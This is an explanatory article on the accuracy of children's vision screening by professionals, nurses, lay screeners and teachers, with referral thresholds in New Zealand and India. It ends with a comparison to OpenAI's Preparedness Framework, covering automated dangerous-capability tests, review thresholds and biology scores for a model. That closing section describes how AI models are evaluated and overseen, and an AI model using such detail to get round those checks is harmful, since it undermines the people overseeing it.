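McCullough and Saunders also tried to catch the long-sighted children with a second test, in which the child read the chart again through a convex lens of either 2.5 or 4 dioptres. The lens blurs distant letters for a child with normal sight, but a long-sighted child needs a lens like that anyway and can still read through it. A child who reads too well therefore fails the test. They then worked out what would happen if a service referred every child who failed either test.

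| | Letter test alone | With 2.5-dioptre lens | With 4-dioptre lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected children referred (of 54) | 38 | 49 | 49 |
| False referrals (of 230) | 41 | 80 | 90 |
| Sensitivity | 70.4% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 82.2% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 38% | 35% |

With either lens, the blur test found 11 of the 16 children whom the letter test had missed, because it measures something other than the ability to read letters. These children could read the letters, so a second letter test would probably have found few of them.

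When failing either test is enough for a referral, a second test can only add referrals, so sensitivity stays the same or rises and specificity stays the same or falls. The orthoptists' retest in southern England instead removed false referrals, at the risk of missing cases. A service with time for two tests can therefore raise whichever of the two measures matters more to it, while lowering the other.

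McCullough and Saunders decided against the blur test because it took another 80 to 93 seconds per child on average and most of the extra referrals were wrong. With the weaker lens, 50 more children would go to the clinic, and 11 of them would have the target condition. The letter test alone produced about one false referral for each case it found, while the blur test added between three and four for each additional case.

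At £70 an appointment, those 50 referrals would cost £3,500, or about £320 for each additional child found. That is between the costs per child with reduced vision in the two English services, which were roughly £250 and £430 including hospital visits. An ordinary service would probably pay more than £320, because fewer of its children would be long-sighted and because McCullough and Saunders chose the pass marks for the blur test using the same children they tested it on. A stronger objection than cost is that these 11 children could already see well. The case for finding them depends on whether glasses would help them learn, which the study did not examine.

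Referring everyone who is positive on any of several tests also reveals some of the cases that each test misses. In the prostate cancer study that Day and colleagues analysed, men had a blood test and two kinds of scan, and the researchers advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive. A scan could therefore reveal a cancer that the blood test had missed. But 220 men were negative on all three tests and had no biopsy, so it remained unknown whether they had cancer. Only one other man with three negative results had a biopsy, because a computer program had flagged his scan. With only his biopsy result to use, the Begg and Greenes method can produce just two estimates for the 220, either that none had cancer or that all of them did.

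## Nurses, lay volunteers and teachers as screeners

McCullough and Saunders did their own testing, but a first-stage screen saves little money if experienced optometrists have to run it. In the United States, nurses and lay people do most of the screening. The Vision in Preschoolers Study, a large American project, measured how much accuracy a service loses by relying on them. Every child included in its results had a full eye examination, even those who passed the screening.

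In phase I, optometrists and ophthalmologists tried 11 screening tests on 2,588 children in specially equipped vans. *Comparison of Preschool Vision Screening Tests as Administered by Licensed Eye Care Professionals* (2004) reports the results. In phase II, 15 nurses and 16 lay screeners gave four of the tests to 1,452 children aged three to five, all of whom attended Head Start, a programme for low-income families. *Preschool Vision Screening Tests Administered by Nurse Screeners Compared with Lay Screeners* (2005) describes this phase.

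The screeners had one day of instruction, practice sessions and a written test, and an investigator watched each of them test at least two children. The nurses had experience with children, and the lay screeners had finished high school and worked with young children for at least two years. Each child saw a nurse and a lay screener in random order, in a hallway, cafeteria or classroom. An optometrist or ophthalmologist who did not know the screening results then gave the child the full examination. The target conditions were amblyopia, a squint, a significant refractive error, and reduced acuity with no obvious cause. Of the 1,452 children, 462 had at least one.

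Two of the four tests used hand-held autorefractors, the Retinomax and the SureSight, which estimate each eye's focusing error while the child looks at a target. The third used an acuity chart with pictures (a heart, a house, a circle and a square) instead of letters. In the fourth, a depth-perception test, the child wore polarised glasses and pointed to the card on which a face stood out.

### Fixing specificity before comparing sensitivity

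In phase I, the SureSight caught 85% of affected children at its manufacturer's recommended cutoffs, but it failed 38% of healthy ones. With the study group's cutoffs applied to the same readings, it caught 63% and failed 10%. The SureSight and the Retinomax were about equally good when they failed the same share of healthy children, but a buyer who compared only the SureSight's 85% with the Retinomax's 64% would prefer the SureSight.

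The study group therefore fixed specificity first. For each test, they looked at the children without any target condition and moved the cutoff until one in ten of them failed. Then they counted how many affected children failed at that cutoff, which gave the sensitivity at a specificity of 0.90. If one test or one group of screeners still had a higher sensitivity, it could not be because they referred children more readily. (An autorefractor has separate cutoffs for long sight, short sight, astigmatism and the difference between the eyes. Many combinations fail one healthy child in ten, and the study group used the one that caught the most affected children.)

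The blur test in Northern Ireland was evaluated without this step. Adding the blur test raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, so the results don't show whether it was any better than making the letter test harder to pass.

Setting specificity at 0.90 was a judgement about what would be tolerable in mass screening. The study group's *Sensitivity of Screening Tests for Detecting Vision In Preschoolers-targeted Vision Disorders* (2005) notes that some people want a higher specificity where follow-up examinations are very expensive, as in remote areas.

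The study group adjusted the cutoffs separately for nurses and lay screeners. On the Retinomax, for instance, a child failed with 1.75 dioptres of long sight if a nurse did the test and with 1.50 if a lay screener did. A real service would presumably use the same cutoffs for all screeners, and some of the difference between the groups might then appear as false referrals instead of missed cases.

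### Results by test and tester

The table gives sensitivity for any target condition, with specificity at or very close to 0.90. The figures in brackets are for the conditions the study group considered most serious.

| Test | Eye professionals (phase I) | Nurses | Lay screeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinomax autorefractor | 0.64 (0.88) | 0.68 (0.88) | 0.62 (0.85) |
| SureSight autorefractor | 0.63 (0.81) | 0.64 (0.83) | 0.61 (0.82) |
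| Line of symbols at 10 feet | 0.61 (0.77) | 0.49 (0.60) | 0.37 (0.50) |
| Single symbols at 5 feet | not tested | not tested | 0.61 (0.78) |
| Depth perception | 0.44 (0.72) | 0.45 (0.58) | 0.40 (0.56) |

The choice of screener made little difference with an autorefractor. Using the Retinomax, nurses found 6 more of every 100 affected children than lay screeners did, a small but probably real difference. With the SureSight, the gap was 3 in 100, which could easily be due to chance. The differences were larger with the line of symbols, where professionals found 61% of affected children, nurses 49% and lay screeners 37%.

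An autorefractor leaves less to the screener's judgement because it takes the measurement itself and prints a score for how reliable the reading is. If the score is too low, the screener tries again, taking up to three readings in all. *Findings From The Vision In Preschoolers (VIP) Study* (2009) looked at 771 children who were retested on the Retinomax because their first score was low. Using the more reliable reading raised specificity from 0.81 to 0.86, with no significant change in sensitivity. The orthoptists in southern England got a similar benefit from their retest, but they had to decide for themselves when to distrust a result.

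### A chart redesigned for lay screeners

The lay screeners' 37% comes from the year before the main trial, when they used the chart in the study's van, where it was quiet. A child had to name or match a row of printed symbols from ten feet away. The study group thought the result was poor enough to justify a new chart.

On the new chart, the child sits five feet away and sees one symbol at a time through a window in a disk. Bars around the symbol preserve the crowding that makes a chart sensitive to amblyopia. The disk sits on a lit stand, and the screener has a score sheet that lists the symbols in the order they appear. The following year, lay screeners used this version in ordinary Head Start rooms and found 61% of affected children, the same share the professionals had found with the old chart. They found 78% of children with the most serious conditions, compared with 77% for the professionals.

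The study group suggests that a screener can hold a child's attention more easily at five feet, that each new symbol in the window is a novelty, and that one symbol is less confusing than a row. The 2009 summary also lists the better score sheet as a possible reason. Nobody tested these changes separately, so any of them could have produced most of the effect. Getting more children to take part was probably not the reason, since 99.4% could do the practice task with either chart.

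The before-and-after comparison also involves different children in different years. But in the main trial, nurses used the old chart and lay screeners used the new one on the same children, and the lay screeners found 61% of the affected children while the nurses found 49%. The better chart more than made up for the lay screeners having less medical background. The nurses might have done even better with the new chart, but they never used it. This is a good reason for anyone designing a first-stage screen to try simplifying the test before paying for longer training.

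### Serious cases and mild ones

A sensitivity of 0.68 means that the test misses almost a third of cases, and how bad that is depends on which cases they are. Before looking at any data, the study group sorted the target conditions into three levels: very important to detect and treat early, important to detect early, and useful to detect. Severe long sight and a constant squint, for example, belong to the top level, while milder long sight that is equal in both eyes belongs to the bottom one.

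With the Retinomax, nurses found 88% of the 210 children at the top level, 59% of the 144 in the middle and 39% of the 108 at the bottom. Lay screeners found 85%, 49% and 36%. The nurses' advantage was mostly in the middle level. At the top level, nurses missed about 25 children and lay screeners about 32, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses using the old chart missed 84 children at that level.

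The overall figure is an average of the three levels, weighted by the number of affected children in each. If only a fifth of the affected children had been at the top level, with the rest split evenly between the other two, the nurses' overall sensitivity would have been 57% instead of 68%, even with the same sensitivity at each level. Two tests can also have the same overall sensitivity but perform differently at each level. Lay screeners found 61% of affected children with both the SureSight and the new chart, but the SureSight was slightly better for the most serious conditions (82% against 78%) and the chart for the mildest (40% against 34%).

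The autorefractors had an advantage at the top level because 198 of those 210 children had a large focusing error, which autorefractors measure. A service that aims mainly to find amblyopia, as England's does, might rank the tests differently. Lay screeners found 87% of the children with amblyopia using the new chart and 81% using the Retinomax. Nurses using the Retinomax also found 87%.

### Raising specificity from 0.90 to 0.94

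In phase I, the study group also compared the tests at a specificity of 0.94, because two photoscreeners with fixed pass marks had reached that level. They then calculated how specific the tests would be if they had to find 95% of the most serious cases. The table includes retinoscopy, in which a clinician shines a light into the eye and judges the focusing error from the reflection. It was one of the best tests, but the study group left it out of phase II because it needs too much skill for nurses or lay screeners.

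| Phase I test | Any condition, specificity 0.90 | Any condition, specificity 0.94 | Most serious, specificity 0.90 | Most serious, specificity 0.94 | Specificity if 95% of the most serious are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinoscopy | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Retinomax | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SureSight | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Line of symbols | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.38 |

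Healthy children far outnumber affected ones, so a gain of four percentage points in specificity can affect more children than a loss of twelve in sensitivity. The National Eye Institute's *Trained Screeners Can Identify Preschoolers With Vision Disorders* (2005) cites an estimate that up to 15% of preschool children have a condition that could reduce their vision if left uncorrected. Among 1,000 children of whom 150 are affected, raising the Retinomax's specificity from 0.90 to 0.94 would cut false referrals from 85 to 51 and cases found from 96 to 78. The service would avoid about two false referrals for each extra case it missed. If only 50 of the 1,000 children were affected, it would avoid about six.

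At a specificity of 0.90, the four tests perform almost equally well, with overall sensitivities between 0.61 and 0.64. They differ much more when a service requires them to find 95% of the most serious cases. Retinoscopy would then fail 19% of healthy children, while the line of symbols would fail 62%, too many for a useful screen. A comparison at a fixed specificity is fair only at that specificity, so a service should compare tests near the level at which it plans to use them.

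### Adding a test for squint

American guidelines often recommend a depth-perception test alongside the acuity chart, because a child with a squint usually has poor depth perception. The study group therefore calculated the effect of referring any child who failed either test.

McCullough and Saunders kept the same pass mark for the letter test when they added the blur test, but the American study group held specificity at 0.90 for the two tests combined. Healthy children who failed the depth test counted towards the one in ten allowed to fail, so the other test had to become easier to pass. For example, when professionals combined the Retinomax with the depth test in phase I, the cutoff for long sight had to rise from 1.50 to 2.75 dioptres.

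When nurses added the depth test to the Retinomax, sensitivity for squint rose by 19 percentage points but overall sensitivity fell by 5. Only 47 children had a squint, so the nurses found about 9 more of them. They found about 23 fewer affected children in total, so they must have missed about 32 more children with other problems. Lay screeners did better with the added test. When they added it to the SureSight, sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points for squint and 7 for the most serious conditions, while overall sensitivity barely changed. Adding it to the new chart raised sensitivity for squint by 10 points and did not change overall sensitivity.

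*Does Assessing Eye Alignment along with Refractive Error or Visual Acuity Increase Sensitivity* (2007) re-examined these results, correcting for the large number of comparisons. Of the phase II combinations, only the lay screeners' SureSight and depth test still had a statistically significant gain in sensitivity for squint. The study group left each programme to decide whether to add the depth test, depending on its aims and budget. The depth test took about three minutes per child, compared with two for an autorefractor.

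### Why an ordinary programme might find fewer cases

The study group invited every child who had failed Head Start's own vision screening, but only a random sample of those who had passed. This gave them enough affected children without having to examine many thousands of healthy ones. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted the specificity figures, but not the sensitivity figures, as if the usual one child in six had failed the earlier screening.

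In the 2007 paper, 521 children had one of the most serious conditions over the three years of the study, and 461 of them (88%) had already failed the Head Start screening. If we apply the one-in-six weighting to these children, as in Begg and Greenes's correction, that share falls to about 56%. In an ordinary population, then, nearly half of the serious cases would be children whom an earlier screen had passed, and they are probably harder for any screen to find. If the nurses with the Retinomax found only 60% of such children, their sensitivity for serious conditions would be about 78% in an ordinary population, instead of 88%.

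The study group also chose the cutoffs using the same children on whom it then measured sensitivity, so some of the apparent accuracy could come from cutoffs that happened to suit those children. In phase I, the group checked this for the Retinomax by applying the first year's cutoffs to the second year's children. Sensitivity was still 0.64 and specificity still 0.90, which is reassuring about the machine when professionals use it. The phase II paper reports no such check for the nurses, the lay screeners or the new chart.

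Each child also went through six to eight screening procedures, and some children may have failed because they were tired. The study group originally planned a third phase, in which ordinary screeners would test an unselected group of children. That phase would have settled much of this, but the 2009 summary describes the study as having only two phases.

### Student volunteers in Canada

More training does not guarantee better screeners. In *Paediatric vision screening by non-healthcare volunteers* (2019), Sabri, Easterbrook and colleagues gave eight undergraduates 40 hours of training and had them screen 690 children at nine schools in Hamilton, Ontario, and an optometrist tested the same children. The students failed 37 of the 46 children whom the optometrist failed on acuity, a sensitivity of 80%. But they also failed 160 of the other 644, so their specificity was 75% and only 19% of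 their referrals would have been correct.

The students' 80% sensitivity was higher than any the American lay screeners achieved, but the students failed healthy children two and a half times as often. A failed test in Hamilton multiplied the odds that a child had a problem by 3.2, compared with about 6 for an American lay screener using the Retinomax. The two studies had different target conditions, so the comparison is rough.

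The students also differed greatly, although all eight had the same training. Sabri and colleagues measured how well each student's results agreed with the optometrist's on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For distance acuity in the right eye, the best student scored 0.91 and the worst 0.24. A service that checks only its screeners' average agreement would not notice that some of them are close to guessing.

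### Teachers

Teachers are already in the school and know the children, which makes them the cheapest screeners in places with few eye specialists. *Effectiveness of school vision screening by teachers* (Umesh, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combined nine studies from China, Iran, Thailand, India, Vietnam and Liberia. All the teachers had some training, usually a day or less in the studies that recorded its length. Their pooled sensitivity was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.76), and their pooled specificity was 0.96.

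Umesh and colleagues then removed two studies, one from Iran and one from Liberia, because their sensitivity was poor and their confidence intervals were wide. Removing them raised the pooled sensitivity to 0.70 and left specificity at 0.96. The abstract gives only the higher sensitivity.

The 0.65 is the better estimate. The review was measuring sensitivity, so removing studies because their sensitivity was low raises the average. Wide intervals are also a poor reason to remove studies, since a meta-analysis already gives imprecise studies less weight. The intervals were wide because few children had impaired vision, 56 in Iran and 24 in Liberia. Teachers found 21 and 6 of them. Even allowing for chance, the true sensitivity was probably no higher than about 51% in Iran and 45% in Liberia, so these studies are fairly good evidence that teachers sometimes screen badly. The review also kept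 other results just as low, including a sensitivity of 0.25 from Thailand.

Across the nine studies, sensitivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, so neither average is a good predictor of a new programme's sensitivity. Part of the spread comes from the referral threshold, which differed between studies. One Indian study applied different thresholds to the same pupils. The children's age also mattered. In Thailand, teachers found 25% of affected children in pre-primary classes and 59% in primary schools. The pre-primary teachers said testing very young children was complicated and slow and took at least two adults.

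Motivation also seems to have mattered. The researchers in Liberia blamed the poor results partly on teachers who had little interest in doing the tests. In one very large Indian programme, teachers were so afraid of missing a child that they failed nearly half of those with normal vision, which gave a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.53. They also used a stricter threshold than most of the other studies, so fear was not the only cause. The exact figures need some caution, because the counts in the review imply that 54% of the pupils had impaired vision. Selecting the teachers did not solve the problem either. In another Indian study, selected teachers had a sensitivity of 0.44 and a specificity of 0.91, compared with 0.36 and 0.96 when every class teacher took part.

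Umesh and colleagues also suggest that sensitivity was low in some studies because few of the children had impaired vision. A low base rate cannot reduce sensitivity by itself, because sensitivity is calculated only among affected children. It could reduce it indirectly, for instance if the cases in those schools were also milder, or if teachers who rarely saw a case stopped expecting one.

The teachers' figures look better than they would against a full eye examination, because the reference standard was a vision screening by an eye professional. Umesh and colleagues excluded studies that used a comprehensive examination. In Northern Ireland, optometrists using a letter chart found only 70% of affected children. If teachers find 65% of the children who would fail such a screening, they find a little under half of the affected children. This estimate is rough because most of the pupils in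 the teacher studies were older.

Ordinary programmes may do even worse. *Barriers and limitations of conventional oculovisual screening methods in children* reports that teachers and community health workers who screen children often have no structured training. The school nurses in southern England had none either.

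## Moving the referral threshold in New Zealand

The American study group adjusted its cutoffs to compare tests fairly, but a screening service can also move its referral threshold to change how many children it refers. Researchers in New Zealand have estimated the effect of doing so there. New Zealand tests four-year-olds' eyesight as part of a free national health check, the B4 School Check. Vision hearing technicians, who are lay screeners, do most of the testing. The Ministry of Health's *National Vision and Hearing Screening Protocols* (2021) require technicians to hold or be working towards a certificate in screening, and to screen for at least 16 hours a week.

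The technician stands four metres away and shows the child one crowded letter at a time from a book called the Parr chart. The score is the smallest size at which the child matches two letters out of three. A score of 6/9 means that the child has to be six metres from letters that someone with standard sight could read from nine. The chart has only five sizes:

| Chart line | 6/6 | 6/9 | 6/12 | 6/18 | 6/30 |
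|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logMAR | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

In 2010, technicians referred children who scored worse than 6/9 in either eye, or whose eyes differed by more than one line. Since the chart has no line between 6/9 and 6/12, "worse than 6/9" means 0.30 or worse. The next possible threshold, "worse than 6/12", means 0.48 or worse. The English chart goes up in steps of 0.025, so an English service could try a threshold between these two, but New Zealand would need a new chart to do so.

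### What the hospital found

*Preschool children's vision screening in New Zealand* (Langeslag-Smith, Vandal and colleagues, 2015) compared a year of screening results from South Auckland with hospital records. Technicians referred 698 of about 5,000 children tested, or 14%, nearly four times the rate in the two English services. The hospital saw 556 of them.

The paper gives a positive predictive value of 31%, which is the share of the eyes that failed that had a disorder the hospital treated. Counted by child, 230 of the 556 (41%) needed glasses, patching or surgery, and this is the figure to compare with other services. Only 36 of the 556 had amblyopia, the programme's main target.

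The technicians' scores often differed from the hospital's, by between −0.39 and +0.23 logMAR for 95% of children. Chen found a much narrower range, 0.18 either way, when one examiner repeated the same test. Langeslag-Smith and colleagues suggest that the charts, the testers' training and the rooms could all have contributed to the differences. With errors that large, many healthy children will fail wherever the threshold is set.

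### From 6/9 to 6/12

Langeslag-Smith and colleagues then modelled a threshold of worse than 6/12. The positive predictive value rose from 31% to 53%, and the negative predictive value fell from 92% to 86%. They concluded that the change would improve the positive predictive value without adversely affecting the negative predictive value.

But a fall from 92% to 86% means the share of passed eyes with a disorder rises from 8% to 14%, and many more eyes pass. The paper doesn't give the counts, but its percentages imply that about 22% of the eyes had a disorder. The table uses that figure to estimate what would happen to 1,000 eyes.

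| Of 1,000 eyes of referred children | Fail if worse than 6/9 | Fail if worse than 6/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, with a disorder | 189 | 109 |
| Fail, without a disorder | 420 | 96 |
| Pass, with a disorder (missed) | 31 | 111 |
| Pass, without a disorder | 360 | 684 |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 53% |
| Negative predictive value | 92% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 50% |

The number of missed eyes more than triples, and the test now detects only half of the affected eyes. The negative predictive value hardly changes, because the number of eyes that pass doubles and most of the extra ones are healthy. The 50% detection rate is a rough estimate, since the confidence interval for the negative predictive value alone is consistent with anything from about 28% to 63%. A large drop in detection is still plausible, because the treated children's acuity averaged 0.34 at their first hospital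 assessment, only just worse than 6/12.

The new threshold would pass about four more healthy eyes for each extra eye with a problem that it missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. The extra misses would be eyes that can read the 6/12 line, which is the acuity New Zealand accepts for driving. Getting weak glasses later may do a child little harm, but a child with amblyopia could miss the best years for treatment.

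The loss would also be smaller when counted in children than in eyes, because one failed eye is enough for a referral. The model changed only the acuity threshold, so a service could keep the rule about unequal eyes. The service would then still refer a child who scored 6/6 with one eye and 6/12 with the other, a pattern that can indicate amblyopia.

### Eyes that passed and children who passed

The hospital examined only referred children, so the passed eyes in this analysis mostly belong to children whose other eye failed. Problems often affect both eyes, so these passed eyes are more likely to have a disorder than the eyes of a child who passed with both. The 92% and 86% therefore don't show how many of the children who passed had a problem. The paper's 47% specificity has the same limitation. If the whole programme had passed only 47% of healthy children, technicians would have referred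 more than half of the children they tested, but they referred 14%.

*Vision screening in New Zealand* (2019), an audit of two other districts, does cover children who passed. It compared 2,109 children's screening results with eye-clinic records and found a negative predictive value between 97.8% and 99.7%. The paper describes it as reassuring that screening missed very few children with impaired vision. But only 116 of the children had been to the clinics, and the audit seems to have counted the rest as healthy, so the negative predictive value may be too high (verification bias).

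Even without that bias, the lower negative predictive value is not very reassuring. The audit's sensitivity ranged from 54.7% to 94.7%, and the arithmetic works only if the lowest sensitivity goes with the lowest negative predictive value, at a base rate of about 4.5%. At that base rate, passing every child untested would give a negative predictive value of 95.5%. The screen improved on that by about two percentage points and missed almost half of the known cases.

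### Three thresholds in Delhi

A study from India seems to show that a service can relax its threshold with almost no drawback. Saxena and colleagues (2015) had 40 teachers in Delhi test 9,838 pupils aged 6 to 15, and compared their results with those of primary eye care workers. The counts below come from the review by Umesh and colleagues.

| | Worse than 6/9.5 (0.20) | Worse than 6/12 (0.30) | Worse than 6/15 (0.40) |
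|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, according to the eye care workers | 1,437 | 878 | 675 |
| Cases the teachers referred | 1,138 | 676 | 373 |
| Missed cases | 299 | 202 | 302 |
| False referrals | 560 | 264 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Teachers correctly identified 1,138 children at the stricter threshold and 676 at 6/12, although Reddy and Bassett (2017), in *Developing better strategies for school eye health screening in India*, write that the number was the same with about half the referrals. Only the sensitivity stayed about the same, because the definition of a case changed along with the threshold. For the stricter threshold, a case was a pupil who scored worse than 6/9.5 with the eye care worker. For the 6/12 threshold, it was a pupil who scored worse than 6/12, so 559 pupils with milder problems no longer counted as cases that teachers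 could miss.

If the definition stayed the same, all 1,437 pupils in the first column would still count. At the 6/12 threshold, the teachers referred 940 pupils, at least 676 of them from this group. Sensitivity would therefore be between 47% and 65%, down from 79%. At 6/15, it would be between 26% and 32%.

A service might reasonably decide to look only for pupils whose vision is worse than 6/12. It could still find more of them by referring at 6/9.5, because some of the 202 pupils whom the teachers missed at 6/12 would probably have failed the 6/9.5 line.

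*Assessing the Accuracy and Feasibility of a Refractive Error Screening Program*, a study of Thai teachers, avoids the problem by estimating how many children would get glasses at each threshold. It projects its results onto Thailand's 1.6 million pre-primary pupils. With a threshold of 0.20, teachers would refer about 887,000 children and 42,000 would get glasses. With 0.30, they would refer 53,000 and 17,000 would get glasses. Using 0.20 instead of 0.30 therefore adds about 33 referrals for each extra child who gets glasses, while using 0.30 leaves out 60% of the children who would have got glasses at 0.20.

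Neither threshold is obviously right. The International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness (IAPB) recommends 6/9 for school screening because children have such good visual potential, even though this can mean more false referrals and higher costs. Reddy and Bassett accept either threshold, and note that children need better distance vision where blackboards are poor or classrooms are badly lit.

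### Children who recovered without treatment

In South Auckland, 112 of the 556 children also saw poorly at their first hospital examination, but their acuity later became normal without treatment. Langeslag-Smith and colleagues counted them as false referrals. The English audit counted a referral as correct if the child had reduced vision from any cause. Under that definition, most of the 112 would have been correct referrals, and the share of correct referrals would have been about 60% instead of 41%.

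Nobody knows why these children improved. Langeslag-Smith and colleagues note that parts of the visual system are still developing at that age, and that crowded letters may be harder for children than for adults. Experienced staff measured acuity on a standard chart at the first visit, but these children's results still overlapped with those of children who needed glasses, so no acuity threshold could have separated the two groups.

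Having technicians retest the children after a few months might have done so. If all 112 had recovered by then, the hospital would have seen 444 children instead of 556, and 52% of them would have needed treatment. Some of the children with normal acuity at the hospital would probably have passed the retest too. In the Multi-Ethnic Pediatric Eye Disease Study, which the paper cites, a quarter of preschool children had reduced acuity at first, and 81% of those improved on retesting.

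Unlike a laxer threshold, a retest can remove a false referral without automatically passing every child with a mild problem. But as in southern England, a child with poor sight may pass the second time by chance, and waiting delays treatment. The South Auckland children were four years and four months old on average when tested, so most could wait three to six months and still start treatment by five. The paper doesn't report how long the 112 took to recover, though, so it's little help in choosing the interval. A technician also has to find the child again, which is harder in remote areas with few visits.

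### Referred children who never reach the clinic

A referral helps only if the family attends the appointment. *Eye care following pre-school vision screening* (Findlay, Anstice and colleagues, 2024) followed 176 referred children from a large New Zealand cohort. Of these, 38 (21.6%) did not attend a referral appointment. Of the 138 who did attend, 29 (21.0%) missed at least one follow-up appointment.

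If 78.4% of affected children attend after a referral, a test with a sensitivity of 70% gets only 55% of them to a specialist. With the range from the 2019 audit, the figure is between 43% and 74%. (Some families may have gone elsewhere. In South Auckland, another provider had seen 9% of the referred children who never reached the hospital.)

The losses differ between ethnic groups. The percentages in Findlay and colleagues' abstract imply that 10 of 28 Māori children, 11 of 42 Pacific children and 17 of 106 European or other children did not attend. With a test that detects 70% of affected children, the programme would get 45% of affected Māori children to a specialist, compared with 59% of affected European or other children. These groups are small, but other evidence is consistent with this pattern. More than half of the 602 South Auckland families who declined screening lived in the most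 deprived areas. According to the University of Auckland, Māori and Pacific children and those in deprived areas are also less likely to get a complete test.

Raising attendance from 78% to 90% would get roughly as many affected children to a specialist as using a stricter threshold to raise the test's sensitivity from 70% to 80%, and it would not make any more healthy children fail. Among the children in the South Auckland records whom the hospital did not see, the most common reasons were that staff could not contact the parents (26%) or that the family missed the appointment (22%), so efforts to raise attendance could start there. Cost may also matter. The New Zealand Government's leaflet for families, *Referral for a full vision assessment* (2026), warns of a possible wait at the hospital and a likely fee at a private optometrist, though some families can get a subsidy.

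### The protocol since 2015

The Ministry of Health did not adopt the laxer threshold in its 2021 protocol, the latest national version available. Under the protocol, technicians refer a child who scores "6/12 or worse" in either eye, which on the Parr chart is the same as "worse than 6/9". The wording resembles the change Langeslag-Smith and colleagues modelled, but under their proposal a child who scored 6/12 would pass.

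The protocol includes a retest, mainly for children who see better than those who fail. If a four-year-old scores 6/6 with one eye and 6/9 with the other, the technician tests the child again within three to six months, to see whether one eye is improving or getting worse. If nothing has changed, the technician refers the child. In 2010, a one-line difference between the eyes was not a reason for referral, so this rule can only add referrals. A child who narrowly fails at 6/12 gets no second test, unless the child had trouble understanding the first. The same technicians follow a different rule for hearing. If a child hears the louder tone in both ears but misses a quieter one, they test the child's hearing again, normally within three months, before any referral for hearing loss.

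*Vision for learning study tracks eyecare gaps* (Bradley, 2026) describes a study that may provide better evidence on missed cases. Researchers at the University of Auckland gave full eye examinations to 1,200 seven-year-olds at 80 schools, and hope to compare the results with the children's earlier screening. Unlike the hospital in South Auckland, they examined children who had passed the screening as well as those who had failed. The examinations came three years after the B4 School Check, so some of the problems they find will have developed since then, and some that the technicians missed will have resolved. The team had not released any results by June 2026.

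## Automated tests before expert review at AI developers

New Zealand's vision screening technicians refer every child who scores 6/12 or worse, without debating individual cases. Companies that build the most capable AI models also run cheap tests before expensive ones, but they leave much more to judgement. One detailed example is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

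The target conditions are levels of dangerous capability in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches High, for example, when it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is developing a Critical one. Missing a dangerous model could therefore do far more harm than leaving a child's weak eye untreated.

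### From test score to decision

OpenAI first decides what to test. Its tests cover every frontier model it plans to release, any AI agent that is a substantial advance, and changes such as letting the public download a model. A smaller model derived from one that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no new safeguards. A school service tries to test every child in a year group, while OpenAI has to judge whether a new system could plausibly have reached a threshold.

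Each covered model then goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure a proxy for the dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which serves as a referral threshold. A high score is the worrying result, whereas vision screening refers children who read too few letters.

Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has reached the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is an expert review that can include attacks by human specialists, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organisation. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), deep dives also check that the automated tests measure the right things.

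Crossing an indicative threshold therefore doesn't force a referral. The group can skip expert review and go straight to safeguards, much as if a school gave a child glasses based only on the letter chart. It could also decide that the high scores are misleading, because OpenAI bases the decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the scores stay under the thresholds, the group may end the inquiry there, just as a child who passes vision screening goes home without seeing a specialist. But the group can still order a deep dive on a model with low scores, while an English screener can't choose to refer a child who passes.

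The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. In southern England, orthoptists managed the clinic that judged other orthoptists' referrals, which was a weakness in the audit. The overlap is greater at OpenAI, which builds the model, tests it, reviews the results and earns money from its release.

Outside experts sometimes examine a model that has passed. OpenAI first applied this version of the framework to o3 and o4-mini, and the Safety Advisory Group found both below High in all three areas. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* also reports tests by outside organisations. Pattern Labs, a security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. METR spent 15 days on the two models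 and didn't think its results showed that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but warned that tests of a finished model allow only limited assurances. These results make it less likely that o3 was a missed case, much as a specialist's examination would for a child who had passed screening.

### Scores and thresholds in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, gives scores and indicative thresholds for biology. The table shows the four tests for the High level.

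| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the thresholds are each set at a score that would beat about 80% of specialists. For the multiple-choice test, the threshold is the score a group of experts would get by answering each question with its members' most common choice.

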